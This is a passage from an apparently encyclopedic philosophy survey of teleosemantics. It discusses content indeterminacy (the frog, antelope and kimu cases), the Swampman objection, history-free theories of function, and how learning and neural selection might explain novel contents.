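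Fodor blamed the problem on selection being "extensional", meaning that it depends on when a trait was useful, not on how anyone describes those occasions. Papineau, in *Teleosemántica e Indeterminación*, the Spanish translation of a 1998 paper, agrees that the frog is a problem but rejects this explanation. Biologists want to know why a trait helped, not only when. Polar bears' coats were always both warm and heavy, but only the warmth explains why the bears did well.

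If only the occasions mattered, the problem would extend far beyond flies. Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, considers the property of being an insect before some future date or an airgun pellet after it. Everything that has ever fed a frog has had this property. Some principle has to rule out such properties, but every science needs that principle, so the lack of it is not an objection to teleosemantics in particular.

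Selection can distinguish between two properties that always occur together if only one of them made a difference. The frog is a harder case because both properties made a difference. The darkness and movement of flies set off the snap, and their nutrients kept the frog alive.

### Chains of effects

In Neander's example, selection in a population of antelopes favours a trait that alters the structure of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. The change increases the antelopes' oxygen uptake, which lets them move to higher ground, where they find richer pasture in summer. Better food makes them more resistant to disease, better at escaping predators and more attractive to mates, so they leave more young. Papineau calls such a series a "concertina". Selection favoured the trait because of all these effects, which raises the question of which one is its function.

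The frog's detector has a concertina of effects too. Responding to small, dark, moving things helped the frog catch them, which fed it and so helped it survive and reproduce. This argument doesn't need Fodor's simplification. Even if many of the specks were inedible, the detector would still have spread because of the whole series of effects.

Papineau uses the concertina against Millikan. Millikan says that R means "food" because snapping helped the frog only when there was food. But food that causes an allergic reaction doesn't help the frog either, and food that makes it sterile contributes nothing to selection. Papineau asks why, by Millikan's reasoning, R doesn't mean "something that preserves health" or "something that increases reproduction".

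### Where a desire for food stops

This matters even more for desires, because Papineau uses their content to work out the content of beliefs. A desire for food also has a concertina of effects, from the movements that get the food to the good health and children that may follow. Yet someone who wants food and eats it has surely satisfied her desire, even if she dies childless.

Papineau stops the series at the desire's specific function, which he finds with a test that Neander devised for cases like the antelopes. Neander accepts that all the effects in the series are functions of the trait, and asks which missing effect would show that the trait *itself* had malfunctioned. An antelope may take up no extra oxygen only because its lungs are bad, but if its haemoglobin has the ordinary structure, the trait has failed.

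The test excludes the later effects of a desire for food, because a failure to digest food is a failure of the stomach, not of the desire. Papineau excludes the earlier effects because they depend on the person's beliefs. The same desire makes her lift a spoon if she thinks there is food on it, and walk across the room if she thinks there is food in a cupboard on the other side. Getting food is the first result the desire is supposed to produce whatever she believes.

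Papineau argues that people's desires stop short of reproduction by contrasting people with imaginary "super-brains", which choose every action by working out what will maximise their reproductive success. A super-brain might want ice cream as a means to that end, but it would stop wanting it on learning that ice cream was bad for its reproductive prospects, whereas people carry on wanting it. Presumably our ancestors could not do a super-brain's calculations reliably in the time available, so selection gave them desires for intermediate things, such as food and shelter, that tended to go with reproductive success.

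This is a good reason to deny that wanting food is a way of wanting descendants. It is less clear that the test picks out exactly food as what the desire is for. Someone with a paralysed arm may get no food although nothing is wrong with her desire. If we count only failures caused by a fault in the desire itself, its specific function seems to be only something like making her pursue food. Papineau can reply that the function belongs to the whole psychological system that the desire activates. But then we need to know where that system ends before we can say whether the desire is for food in the hand, in the mouth or in the stomach.

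The test also distinguishes only between effects that follow one another. Getting food into the stomach and getting protein into the stomach may be a single event, in which case the test gives no reason to prefer either description. Schulte (2019), in *Naturalizing the content of desire*, goes further and argues that naturalists have no right to assume that any version of this approach to desire will prove correct.

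### The kimu

In the antelope and frog examples, each effect leads to the next. Pietroski's story of the kimu has a different structure. The kimu climb the hill at dawn because they enjoy B, the state that red things cause in them, but the mutation that produced B spread only because the climb kept them away from the snorf.

The climb lets the kimu see red and also keeps them safe, but seeing red does not cause the safety. The two go together only because the red things happen to be where the snorf are not. If there were a red flag among the snorf, a kimu could see red there without being safe.

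B is about the absence of snorfs on Millikan's theory and about red on Neander's. So the story doesn't refute every teleological theory, though Pietroski suspected it might.

Price defends Millikan by arguing that avoiding predators is the better reason to climb. This defence assumes that we ascribe contents to make sense of behaviour. One possible reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that content may have a different role in the sciences of the mind, which aim to explain how a creature manages to see and act at all.

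Neander's theory covers only perception, not what the kimu *want*. Papineau's theory of desire seems to give two answers. Darwinian selection favoured the kimu's liking for red because it took them out of the valley, and the sight of red was a side effect, like the thump of a heart. But Papineau also counts learning as a form of selection. If each kimu keeps climbing because earlier climbs rewarded it with B, learning favoured the climb because it led to the sight of red. Pietroski's story is consistent with either process. If both occurred, the fact that selection occurred doesn't settle which one fixes the content of the desire, so a defender of selection must also say which does.

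### Is it ad hoc to choose?

The philosopher Paul Sheldon Davies draws a general objection from difficulties like these. The conditions that explain why a mechanism succeeded usually outnumber the things a state is about, so defenders of teleosemantics must favour some of these conditions and ignore the others. Davies thinks this makes their explanations ad hoc and deprives the theory of the scientific respectability they hoped to get from evolutionary biology.

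A rule for choosing one content can add something to selection without being ad hoc, provided there is a reason to accept it besides its giving the desired answer. Neander has such a reason, because selection could not have favoured a sensitivity to nourishment that no frog's visual system had. Papineau objected to an earlier version of her view. He argued that "detecting small black things" is not an effect of the frog's detector, whose effects are that the tongue shoots out, that the frog catches something, and so on. In his view, describing the snap as a response to black things and not to food assumes what the theory was meant to explain. Neander's later appeal to causal sensitivity seems to answer much of this, because an experimenter can check whether a pellet sets off the detector as readily as a fly.

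Nicholas Agar avoids the choice by including in the content every property that played a causal role, so that R means "small, dark, moving frog food". Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, replies that this gives a single content but an implausible one. By the same method, a dragonfly would represent its prey as black, small, nutritious, free of poison and good for its fitness, and no scientist describes dragonflies that way.

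Martinez asks instead why the properties occur together. Small, dark, nutritious things keep turning up in the frog's surroundings because flies are a kind of animal whose biology holds these properties together. Without such a kind, selection would have had nothing stable to work on. Martinez therefore takes the kind itself to be the content, so that R means "fly". Artiga objects that the pattern of light on the retina also occurs regularly with flies, and nothing in the proposal excludes it. Artiga also objects that animals seem to represent redness, which is probably not a kind of this sort.

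Artiga's own proposal combines Millikan's theory with this idea. He begins with the properties that explain how the consumer succeeded in the past, which excludes patterns of light. He then picks the one that best explains why the others occur together. His main example is a group of neurons in dragonflies that fire when a small target moves across the right part of the visual field. The dragonfly then darts after the target and catches it about 95 per cent of the time.

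Suppose for simplicity that dragonflies eat only mosquitoes. The prey is small, winged and nutritious because it is a mosquito. Its size does not explain why it has wings, and its nutritional value explains neither its size nor its wings. So the dragonfly's neurons represent a mosquito. Similarly, honeybees collect water and cool the hive by letting it evaporate. The stuff is liquid, evaporates and cools the hive because it is water, so the bees represent water.

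Real dragonflies also eat aphids, leafhoppers and many other insects. Being a mosquito explains the properties of only some of their prey, and the same is true of being an aphid. Artiga accepts that the content is then "a mosquito or an aphid or a leafhopper", and so on, for which "bug" is a fair approximation. This is a reasonable result, but it means that the precise answer depended on simplifying the dragonfly's diet.

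Artiga answers the charge that his extra condition is ad hoc by pointing out that naturalistic theories already make content depend on what explains what. He adds that the property he selects helps explain behaviour, since it connects what the animal looks for with what it gets. This gives his condition a motive, but Neander has a motive too, and so does Millikan, because a beetle would have fed the frog as well as a fly. Davies's objection is therefore weak against each proposal individually. It has more force against the claim that *selection* fixes the content, because all of these philosophers can accept the same history and still disagree about the content.

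### Living with more than one content

In 1998, when Papineau still doubted that the frog's state has a determinate content, he argued that an animal's desires could fix what its beliefs are about. If an animal wants a fly in particular, as a person might want chocolate and not just any food, then the belief that makes it shoot out its tongue is about a fly, because only a fly would satisfy the desire.

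Dennett sees no problem with this sort of indeterminacy and expects it to be widespread. In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, Millikan traces their disagreement to whether the intentional stance or the *design stance* comes first. We take the design stance when we predict that a thing will do what it was designed to do, for example that a smoke alarm will go off if there is smoke. According to Millikan, Dennett thinks we can find out what natural selection designed something for only by interpreting nature as if it had reasons. Interpretation is *holistic*, meaning that how we read one belief depends on how we read many others. Several readings of the whole may then fit equally well, with nothing to decide between them.

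Millikan replies that natural selection has no beliefs and draws no inferences, so there is no web of nature's beliefs to reinterpret. She also warns against confusing poor evidence about the past with a past that was itself indefinite. Selection can still be indefinite in particular cases. The peacock's tail is supposedly a compromise between flying and attracting mates. Similarly, a sense organ under selection pressure to carry two slightly different kinds of information might produce states whose content is equivocal between them. But in her view, this indefiniteness doesn't spread from one state to the rest of the mind.

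Millikan accepts some indeterminacy in the frog's case. We could explain why snapping helped by citing a fly, nutrition or certain protein molecules, and she doubts there is a principled way to choose. She and Dennett are therefore closer than they first appear. Both allow that some states have no single content, and they disagree mainly about how many states lack one and why.

Bergman argues that teleosemanticists could accept several contents at once. R's contents would include both "there is a speck" and "there is an insect", and each would set its own standard of correctness. If the frog snaps at a pellet, R is correct by the "speck" standard and incorrect by the "insect" standard. The two contents are also useful for different purposes. R is a more reliable sign of specks than of insects, but the snap makes more sense if an insect is there. This would explain why philosophers interested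 in how the eye works prefer "speck" and those interested in how frogs survive prefer "insect".

Bergman admits that the proposal has drawbacks. Correctness would come in degrees and respects, whereas philosophers usually take truth to be all or nothing. His basic version also counts "there is an image on the retina" as a content, which almost nobody accepts. He had earlier defended indeterminacy by comparing it with the vagueness of words like "tall", but he now thinks the two are probably different, because a vague word has no sharp boundary, whereas R clearly meets the conditions for having each of several contents.

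The proposal seems fairly harmless for the frog, since specks were usually insects and we can say everything we need to say about the pellet. The kimu are a harder case, because even if we say that B is right about the red flag and wrong about the danger, we may still want to know whether a kimu that reaches the flag has got what it wanted. People's beliefs are harder still, because hardly anyone doubts that the belief that there is milk in the fridge is about milk. Bergman agrees that a theory would be seriously flawed if it gave such beliefs several contents, and he hopes to show that teleosemantics doesn't do this.

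### How fine a content can selection give?

Selection history excludes the many properties that made no difference to success, even those that were always present, such as the weight of the bear's coat. It usually leaves a small group of properties and effects that all helped cause that success. For the frog, these include being a small dark thing, being an insect and being food.

To narrow this group to one content, Neander also appeals to what the producer was sensitive to, and Millikan to what the consumer needed, though her account still leaves some vagueness. Papineau appeals to the division of labour among the parts of the organism and, for beliefs, to the desires they serve. Martinez appeals to natural kinds, and Artiga to explanatory relations among the properties themselves. Agar adds no way of choosing among the properties, so his contents include many of them at once.

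These additions are facts about organisms and their surroundings, so a theory that uses them can still be naturalistic. However, they weaken the constitutive claim. A history of selection may be part of what makes a state mean "fly" and not "food", but none of these theories gets that result from the history alone.

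## Why should the past matter to what a state means now?

If a state's content depends even partly on past selection, two people could be physically identical and yet only one of them might have beliefs. Many philosophers consider this a reason to reject teleosemantics. Donald Davidson described the best-known case in 1987.

### Swampman

Davidson is standing near a swamp when lightning strikes a dead tree. The lightning reduces his body to its elements and, by pure coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him, made of different molecules. The replica, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, greets Davidson's friends in English, moves into his house and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell the difference.

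Davidson concluded that Swampman has no thoughts. He argued that Swampman can't recognise a friend, because he has never met one, and that he didn't learn the sound "house" in a setting that would give it a meaning. This argument rests on Swampman's lack of a personal history, not on evolution, and Davidson believed that Swampman could acquire thoughts in time. Millikan (1996), in *On Swampkinds*, points out that Swampman also lacks ancestors, which was her main concern when she described her own accidental double.

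Standard teleosemantics implies that Swampman has no beliefs at first. On this view, a state's content depends on its functions, or on those of the mechanisms that produce and use it. On the selected-effects theory, a heart has the function of pumping because it descends from hearts that selection favoured for pumping. Swampman's heart resembles those hearts but doesn't descend from them, and the same is true of every part of his brain. He hasn't learned anything yet, so learning hasn't given his brain states functions either. Nor can they have derived functions, because these have to come from a mechanism that already has a function. So when Swampman first looks at the water around his feet, he doesn't believe that it is wet, and he can't be mistaken about it.

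This argument depends on the coincidence. If a machine had scanned Davidson and built the replica from the scan, the replica's brain would be a copy of one with a history of selection, and a defender of teleosemantics could argue that it had inherited the original's functions.

### Why consciousness makes this harder to accept

We can fairly easily accept that Swampman's heart has no function, since it pumps all the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why his mind is a harder case. Many philosophers find it plausible that a person's conscious experience at a given moment depends only on the physical state of their body at that moment. If they are right, Swampman has whatever experiences Davidson would have had. If he sees a red flower and has a sensation of red, it presumably seems to him that something red is in front of him. But this is already an intentional state, because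 things could be other than they seem.

Dretske avoids this conclusion by denying that experience depends only on someone's present physical state. On his view, Swampman might feel nothing when he burns his hand, even though his nerves and brain do exactly what Davidson's would have done. Neander and Papineau argue instead that someone can be conscious without having any states with content. Their view is easier to accept because it lets Swampman feel pain, but it is hard to imagine a sensation of red during which nothing even seems to be red.

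### Can we trust the intuition?

Neander suggests that our intuitions about Swampman come from our habit of inferring a thing's function from the way it is organised. The habit works well with real animals, because everything in nature that is as intricate as an eye has a history of selection, but it could mislead us about an imaginary one.

Dretske tried to weaken the intuition with an example in which a whirlwind assembles a molecule-for-molecule twin of his Toyota Tercel, fuel gauge included. The gauge would work, but he expects us to agree that it doesn't represent how much fuel is in the tank, because it doesn't have the function of indicating that. However, an ordinary fuel gauge gets its function from people who already have thoughts, so someone could accept what Dretske says about the car and still think that minds are different.

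In *Teleosemantics and Swampman*, Ryder gives a further reason to doubt that Swampman's thoughts are true or false. Davidson may take an elm for a beech. On Ryder's account, this is a mistake because beeches shaped the brain structure he applies to the elm. Swampman has the same structure and would apply it to the same trees, but neither beeches nor elms shaped it. If the structure fits both kinds of tree equally well, there is no reason to say that it is about beeches and he is wrong about the elm.

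Ryder does allow Swampman a "pragmatic" kind of content. A structure in Swampman's brain matches the layout of Davidson's house, which helps explain how he finds his way around it. Similarly, a hiker could use a rock that happened to have the right shape as a model of the house, but the rock wouldn't represent the house.

This argument is convincing for thoughts about particular things and kinds that Swampman has never met. Most philosophers agree that he can't think about Davidson's mother. The argument is less convincing for simple perceptions, such as seeing that something is red. Ryder uses a theory of the cerebral cortex to extend his conclusion to these perceptions. According to that theory, even cells that respond to colours get their content from whatever shaped them. If the theory is wrong, Swampman might still have simple perceptions with content.

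### Water without H2O

Teleosemanticists often compare their theory to the discovery that water is H2O. In 1700, people could imagine water with some other composition, but such water was impossible, because anything other than H2O would only have looked like water. Millikan and Neander likewise hold that Swampman could exist but couldn't have beliefs, because having beliefs depends on having the right history. They conclude that the intuition that he would have beliefs is false. Millikan (2010), in *On Knowing the Meaning; With a Coda on Swampman*, argues more generally that armchair analysis cannot tell us what basic empirical terms mean.

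In 2001, Papineau offered a reply that lets us keep the intuition that Swampman would have beliefs. He treated teleosemantics as a claim about the actual world, where all the states that play the role of beliefs have a history of selection. Swampman doesn't exist, so he isn't a counterexample to that claim.

David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson objected that this makes teleosemantics little different from *analytic functionalism*. On that view, "belief" refers to whatever states play a causal role that involves being produced by certain conditions and leading to certain behaviour. Selection would then be merely a feature of the states that happen to play that role in our world. Schulte similarly argued that if Papineau allows even the possibility of a Swampman with beliefs, he cannot claim to have explained what beliefs are. These objections seem right. Teleosemanticists wanted to claim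 that having beliefs consists in having a history of selection, which cannot be true if Swampman could have beliefs without one.

Millikan and Neander do make this stronger claim, so they need a reason to think that history is to belief as H2O is to water. Millikan's reason depends on what she calls *real kinds*, groups whose members resemble one another for a reason, so that we can learn about some by studying others. A student can learn about frogs by dissecting one, because frogs have a common ancestry and selection has kept them similar. Davidson belongs to one real kind with other humans, because of their shared history, and to another with Swampman, because of their identical structure. But no real kind narrower than "physical object" includes both Swampman and the rest of us. Millikan therefore argues that human psychology doesn't apply to Swampman.

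We can predict that Swampman will salivate when he smells food, since humans generally do and he is a duplicate of one. Millikan replies that this follows only from how we described him, not from any connection in nature between him and humans. Her argument is a good reason not to count Swampman as human, but less clearly a reason to deny that he has beliefs, because animals of very different species represent things too.

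### What makes representations a kind?

In 2020, Schulte pointed out a weakness in the comparison with water. Water is both H2O and the liquid that covers 71 per cent of the Earth's surface, but only being H2O makes it water, because that explains how water behaves. A history of selection doesn't seem to explain what beliefs do in the same way, since Swampman's brain states would do the same things without one.

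Papineau replied in 2022 that Schulte was asking for the wrong explanation. He argued that a kind is natural because a number of its features regularly occur together, and that its nature is whatever explains why they do. For example, swallows, bats and dragonflies that catch insects in the air all have keen senses, large mouths and the ability to swoop. These features go together because natural selection shaped each group separately to catch flying insects, not because the groups inherited them from a common ancestor.

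Papineau thinks representation is a kind whose instances are alike because of their history of selection. Animals in many separate lineages have inner states that guide behaviour suited to conditions around them. Sophisticated eyes alone have evolved independently dozens of times. These animals can usually recognise the same condition from a variety of stimuli, as when a monkey recognises a leopard from different angles, and they adjust their responses through learning. Papineau thinks these systems are similar because selection favoured them all for fitting behaviour to circumstances. He concludes that to represent something is to have a state that was selected for this purpose. On this view, Swampman definitely doesn't represent anything, so Papineau now rejects what he was willing to allow in 2001.

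This reply is better than repeating the comparison with water, because it gives a reason to care about history that has nothing to do with Swampman. But the reply depends on Papineau's view of natural kinds. A critic could say that representation consists in the organisation these animals share, and that selection only explains why so many of them have it. Papineau himself allows that history may not add much to our understanding of how representation works today, and that analysing representation without history can be productive.

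Schulte suggested another way to defend the role of history. We ordinarily think of a belief as something that can be correct or incorrect, and selection would explain this standard even if it doesn't explain what beliefs cause. Papineau objects that theories that don't appeal to history can also distinguish true beliefs from false ones. Whether he is right depends partly on how well those theories account for failure.

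### Functions without history

If R means "food", we can predict that the frog will snap, and also that the snap will feed it when food is within reach. Both predictions would be just as true of a frog that lightning had made a moment ago. Some philosophers therefore still hold that content depends on functions but deny that functions depend on past selection.

Bence Nanay proposes that, roughly, a trait has the function of doing something if doing it *would* contribute to the organism's fitness. A state that directly guides action then represents a condition if indicating that condition would contribute to fitness. Swampman's heart has a function on this account, because pumping helps keep him alive. The account also allows for malfunction, since a heart that has stopped would still help its owner if it pumped.

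The problem is that too many things would be useful. Swampman would also benefit if the state that red things cause in him indicated approaching lightning. By the rough formula, the state would represent lightning and nearly always be wrong. Nanay could count only what a trait might easily have done, but then a heart too badly damaged to pump may no longer have the function of pumping. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Artiga and Garson, among others, have heavily criticised his theory of functions.

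Gualtiero Piccinini instead defines functions as regular contributions to an organism's biological goals, such as survival, development, reproduction and helping relatives. On his account, a stopped heart malfunctions because hearts regularly contribute to survival by pumping. A sensory state represents that something is the case only if the mechanism that produces it has the function of making it carry that information, and the state can guide behaviour accordingly.

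This requires a population for comparison. If a disease blinded everyone, eyes would no longer regularly help people to see, so blind eyes would stop counting as defective unless the comparison included earlier eyes. Piccinini allows the comparison to extend into the past, which helps with such cases but brings back some dependence on history. If lightning had made Swampman with a heart that couldn't pump, it would be unclear which population to compare him with, because he resembles humans but is not descended from them.

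Both theories make it easier to say that Swampman has beliefs, and perhaps easier to discover a trait's functions, since we need to know less about its past. But neither explains malfunction as simply as the selected-effects theory does, because on that theory a stopped heart's function doesn't depend on its present condition or on the condition of other living hearts.

### Optimised, or only as if optimised

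The AI safety researcher Abram Demski describes the choice differently in a blog post, *Teleosemantics & Swampman*. He starts from the idea that something means what it has been optimised to reflect. But "optimised" could mean two things. Something is *historically optimised* if a person, or a process such as natural selection, actually shaped it. It is *structurally optimised* if we can predict many of its features well by supposing that it serves some purpose. Swampman's thoughts are at first only structurally optimised, because we can predict a lot about them by supposing that they are meant to match the world, although nothing has ever made them do so.

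Demski points out that structural optimisation may be too easy to achieve. The universe contains so much gas that its atoms will spell out "1+1=2" somewhere at some moment. If structure alone gives something meaning, this pattern seems to mean that one plus one equals two. We could object that looking for messages is a hopeless way to predict gas in general, but it works very well for this patch at this moment, and Swampman is also a single unlikely case. Demski therefore thinks we can choose either sense, depending on whether we want such accidents to have meaning.

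A commenter on the post replies that Swampman's brain has mechanisms that produce states and others that use them to guide what he does, whereas the pattern in the gas has no mechanism that makes it for another to use. This seems a good reason to treat the two cases differently. But the difference lies in how Swampman works now, so on this view history is only evidence of what his states mean. The commenter also admits that it may be hard to say which of several possible mechanisms a state is for, which history would normally settle.

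Demski also mentions the possibility that Swampman's thoughts mean nothing when he first appears, but that his brain starts to improve them as he looks around and thinks about his situation. They would soon be historically optimised too, whereas the pattern in the gas falls apart before this can happen. Teleosemanticists who count learning as a source of functions can say something similar. Millikan would probably not accept this, because she holds that evolutionary history determines how an individual's own history fixes what their thoughts are about.

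### Lineages and individuals

A different objection applies even to animals with a normal evolutionary history. Javier González de Prado Salas argues that natural selection gives purposes to lineages and not to individuals. If an old frog that will have no more offspring keeps missing flies, natural selection does nothing to correct it, because selection only affects how many descendants a frog leaves, and so how common its traits become in later generations. But when the woman in the kitchen wants a glass of milk, getting the milk is her own purpose, so purposes that belong only to her lineage seem to be the wrong kind.

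Rama (2024), in *The Phylogeny Fallacy and Teleosemantics*, makes a related objection based on the "phylogeny fallacy", the mistake of answering a question about an individual with facts about the evolution of its population. For example, calling a behaviour an instinct doesn't explain how it develops in a particular animal. Rama accepts that past selection can explain why a type of trait has a purpose without supposing that future effects cause present ones. But he thinks a theory of content must also identify the intrinsic properties that make a particular human, and not a rock, an intentional system. Selection explains why types of trait spread through populations, but the mistakes are made by individuals. He argues that teleosemanticists can bridge this gap only by treating evolution as if it explained individual development, for instance through inherited "programs".

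Rama is right that selection doesn't explain how a brain develops or works. But teleosemanticists can leave that explanation to biologists and claim only that history is part of what makes a brain state a representation. They also deny that systems with content must differ intrinsically from systems without it. No intrinsic property distinguishes a real banknote from a perfect forgery, so requiring an intrinsic difference for minds assumes much of what is in dispute.

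A standard also doesn't have to come from what happens to the individual it applies to. If a printer leaves a word out of one copy of *Moby-Dick*, that copy contains an error, even if nobody corrects it, because it is meant to reproduce an earlier text. Similarly, a frog's detector can be subject to a standard set by earlier detectors because it descends from them. This explains how an individual can fail, but perhaps not how it can have a purpose of its own.

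The best answer to this remaining problem is that selection also takes place within individuals. González de Prado and Saborido (2023), in *Biological Purposes Beyond Natural Selection*, define selection broadly as a process that promotes some things and inhibits others because of their effects. Natural selection does this through reproduction, and an animal that learns by trial and error does it by repeating what worked. Garson adds that the brain may keep some connections between neurons and lose others. In these cases, selection changes the individual, so it is natural to call the resulting purposes the individual's own.

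González de Prado and Saborido also include the processes by which organisms regulate themselves. When blood sugar rises, cells in the pancreas detect it and release insulin, which makes muscle and fat cells take up more glucose. Similarly, a cat chasing a mouse keeps adjusting its movements as the mouse turns. To avoid finding purposes everywhere, they require a specialised part of the system to control the rest, which a marble rolling back to the bottom of a bowl lacks.

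Regulation may not be a form of selection. Garson requires a population of items that interact with one another, and blood sugar levels don't form such a population. González de Prado and Saborido reply that selection can happen with only one candidate, as when a single person takes an exam for an award. But whoever set the exam already had a purpose, so the example doesn't show that a regulatory mechanism can create a purpose. Trial-and-error learning is a more convincing case of selection, because an animal tries several things and keeps doing the ones that worked.

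The answer therefore works well for purposes that come from learning. It works less well for a frog that never learns, unless regulation counts as selection. If it does, Swampman will have purposes almost as soon as his pancreas starts to control his blood sugar, although he may need much longer to acquire a belief about beech trees.

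## How can selection account for thoughts about things our ancestors never met?

A person who hears a growl behind her will believe that she is in danger. Natural selection could have favoured the tendency to form such beliefs, because predators were more likely to eat people who lacked it. It can't have favoured beliefs about protons, traffic lights or microwave ovens in the same way. Our ancestors never saw a traffic light, and although their bodies were full of protons, no gene spread because it helped them to think about them. If content depends on what selection favoured, it isn't obvious how anyone can think about these things. Philosophers call this the problem of *novel contents*. It is more pressing than the Swampman problem, because it concerns thoughts that real people have every day.

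Some philosophers, including Kim Sterelny and Neander, use selection to explain only what simple perceptual states are about, and explain concepts by other means. Others think selection can also explain thoughts about things our ancestors never met, either because evolution built mechanisms that produce such thoughts or because learning is itself a kind of selection.

### Functions that depend on the circumstances

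Millikan's answer builds on the derived functions of new bee dances and new chameleon patterns. She calls matching the background a *relational function* of the mechanism that colours a chameleon's skin, because the mechanism is supposed to produce something that bears a certain relation to something else. (Real chameleons may change colour partly to signal to one another, but the example doesn't depend on this.)

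When the chameleon sits on a surface with green and brown blotches, the mechanism has what Millikan calls an *adapted function*, which is to produce green and brown blotches on its skin. Those blotches have the derived function of hiding the chameleon from predators, since that is what the mechanism produces patterns for. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, adds that a product inherits only those functions that the mechanism performs by making the product.

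Millikan (2021), in *Biofunctions*, applies the same reasoning to learning. A baby sea otter learns what to eat from its mother, through a mechanism whose function is to make it eat whatever she eats. If she eats sea urchins, the mechanism produces a state in the baby's brain whose derived function is to make the baby collect and eat sea urchins. If she eats abalones, the state's derived function is to make the baby collect and eat those instead. Selection never had to favour either diet in particular. Such mechanisms can also produce further mechanisms, as when people form a new concept and then use it to form new beliefs.

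A mechanism working in unusual conditions can produce a state that cannot perform its derived function. This allows for false beliefs.

But a belief's function doesn't by itself determine what the belief is about. Kingsbury's *A Proper Understanding of Millikan* gives the example of the first person ever to believe that there is play-dough stuck to her computer mouse. Her belief-forming mechanisms have the function of producing beliefs that help her satisfy her desires and draw further conclusions. The new belief inherits this function, but so does her belief that there is coffee in her mug, so the function doesn't explain why one is about play-dough and the other about coffee.

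Millikan explains the difference by a rule that pairs beliefs with states of affairs, like the one that pairs bee dances with places. Beliefs differ in systematic ways, for example by containing one concept instead of another, and the states of affairs differ in corresponding ways. The rule that explains how beliefs helped people in the past also covers beliefs that nobody had yet formed.

This explanation works for new combinations of old concepts, but the concept of play-dough was itself once new, and that also needs explaining. Roloff suggests that people have a mechanism whose function is to form a concept of whatever they have just encountered. Someone who hears about democracy for the first time forms a concept whose derived function is to collect and store information about democracy. Roloff concludes that the problem of novel contents "just disappears".

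That argument seems to skip a step. The chameleon has one surface under its feet, but a child who first hears about democracy at school also encounters a teacher, a word, an example of an election and the general idea of voting. Something has to make democracy, rather than one of these, what the new concept is supposed to track. Until we know what that is, we have only moved the question about content from the concept to the mechanism that forms it.

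Millikan proposes that people keep or revise their ways of recognising things according to whether the resulting judgements contradict each other. Garson and Papineau (2019), in *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*, illustrate this with a man who takes candyfloss and fibreglass insulation for the same stuff. He eats some candyfloss and judges that the stuff is sweet, then eats some fibreglass and judges that it isn't. The contradiction gives him a reason to split his concept in two. Consistency can't fully explain what a concept is about, since a concept that covered only pink candyfloss might also never lead to a contradiction. But the proposal does make trial and error part of the explanation, which brings it close to the idea that learning is a form of selection.

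### The rat and the two synapses

Garson and Papineau develop this idea with a simplified case. A rat arrives in a place that contains edible red things and inedible blue things. One of its neurons responds to red things and another to blue things. Each has a connection, or synapse, to a third neuron that makes the rat eat. At first the rat tries both kinds of thing, but it gets food only when the "red" synapse makes it eat, so its brain keeps that synapse and eliminates the "blue" one.

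The red synapse is still there because it successfully caused feeding and its rival didn't. Garson and Papineau conclude that its function is to cause feeding in response to these things. This function is new and comes from what happened to this rat, not to its ancestors.

As with the frog, Millikan and Neander would disagree about the content. On Millikan's view, activity in the synapse means that there is something edible, and on Neander's view it means that there is something red. Garson and Papineau don't need to settle this, since on either view the rat has a representation that it didn't have before.

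However, the example shows more clearly how a *state* can be new than how a *content* can be. The rat's ancestors met plenty of edible things, and probably red ones. For a content to be new, the condition that makes the behaviour succeed would have to be new, for instance that a laboratory machine is ready to dispense a pellet. The same reasoning seems to cover that case, but it is harder to extend to thoughts about protons, because they have no such direct link to getting food.

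### Do brains really select?

The evidence that brains work in this way comes mainly from research on dopamine. In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would vigorously stimulate certain regions of their own brains with electricity. Later experiments traced the effect to midbrain neurons that release dopamine. According to a widely accepted hypothesis, these neurons signal *unexpected* rewards rather than rewards in general. Garson and Papineau suggest that bursts of dopamine from these neurons strengthen the synapses involved in the behaviour that led to the reward, though they admit that this link is less well understood.

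A synapse can grow stronger without being selected, though. Many synapses do so because they are often active, which Garson (2012), in *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain*, calls neural *construction*. Something can keep itself going by its effects without having those effects as its function. Panic attacks make people anxiously attentive to their bodies, which brings on further attacks, but causing panic is not the function of panic attacks. For a synapse to have a function, Garson therefore requires that it lasted *instead of* a rival because of what it does. Some synapses do have rivals. In newborn rats, several motor neurons connect to each muscle fibre, and within a few weeks only one remains.

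Some learning involves no such rivalry. If a dog repeatedly hears a bell before it gets food, neurons that respond to the bell become connected to neurons that register food, because they fire together. The connection forms whether or not it has any useful effect. Garson and Papineau agree that this connection can represent that food follows the bell, but they explain this by Millikan's derived functions. They are therefore adding a source of functions to hers rather than replacing it.

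The addition may not be necessary, because the mechanism that rewards useful behaviour is itself a product of natural selection, and Millikan can say that the rat's red synapse gets a derived function from that mechanism. Garson objects that it is often hard to tell which mechanism a function comes from. In English readers, part of the brain responds to words that fit English spelling rules, but writing is too recent for natural selection to have produced this part for reading. Its function might derive from a mechanism for recognising shapes, for communicating or for noticing correlations. This is largely a problem of evidence, but not entirely, because different mechanisms would confer different functions.

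Garson and Papineau also look for a case in which only selection within the brain could supply a function. Drugs such as cocaine and alcohol trigger dopamine whether or not taking them does any good, so the brain keeps synapses that lead people to take them. They find it natural to say that these synapses have the function of getting the drug. They deny that this is a derived function, because the system evolved to reinforce behaviour that has biologically rewarding results.

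Roloff replies that a mechanism can confer derived functions in abnormal conditions too, as belief-forming mechanisms do when they produce false beliefs. This is a good reason to think the synapses have *some* derived function, but it is less clear that the function is to get the drug rather than something beneficial. The difference could affect the content of an addict's brain state. If its function is to get cocaine, it may correctly represent that cocaine is nearby, but if its function is to get something beneficial, it may wrongly represent the cocaine as beneficial.

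### Kingsbury's objection

Kingsbury (2008), in *Learning and Selection*, argues that most learning isn't selection. On the account she adopts, selection requires repeated cycles in which items vary, and differences in how they interact with their surroundings affect how often they are copied. A process without copying is only sorting. For example, waves wear down the softer rocks on a beach first, so eventually only the hard ones remain. But nobody would say that a rock's hardness is *for* resisting the waves, because today's hard rocks don't descend from earlier rocks that did well because they were hard.

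For one thing to be a copy or descendant of another, Kingsbury requires at least that:

1. the two have some properties in common;
2. the earlier one causes the later one to exist; and
3. the later one would have lacked some of those properties if the earlier one had lacked them.

These conditions aren't sufficient. The food she ate last week gave her the energy to get this week's food, but this week's food is not a copy of last week's.

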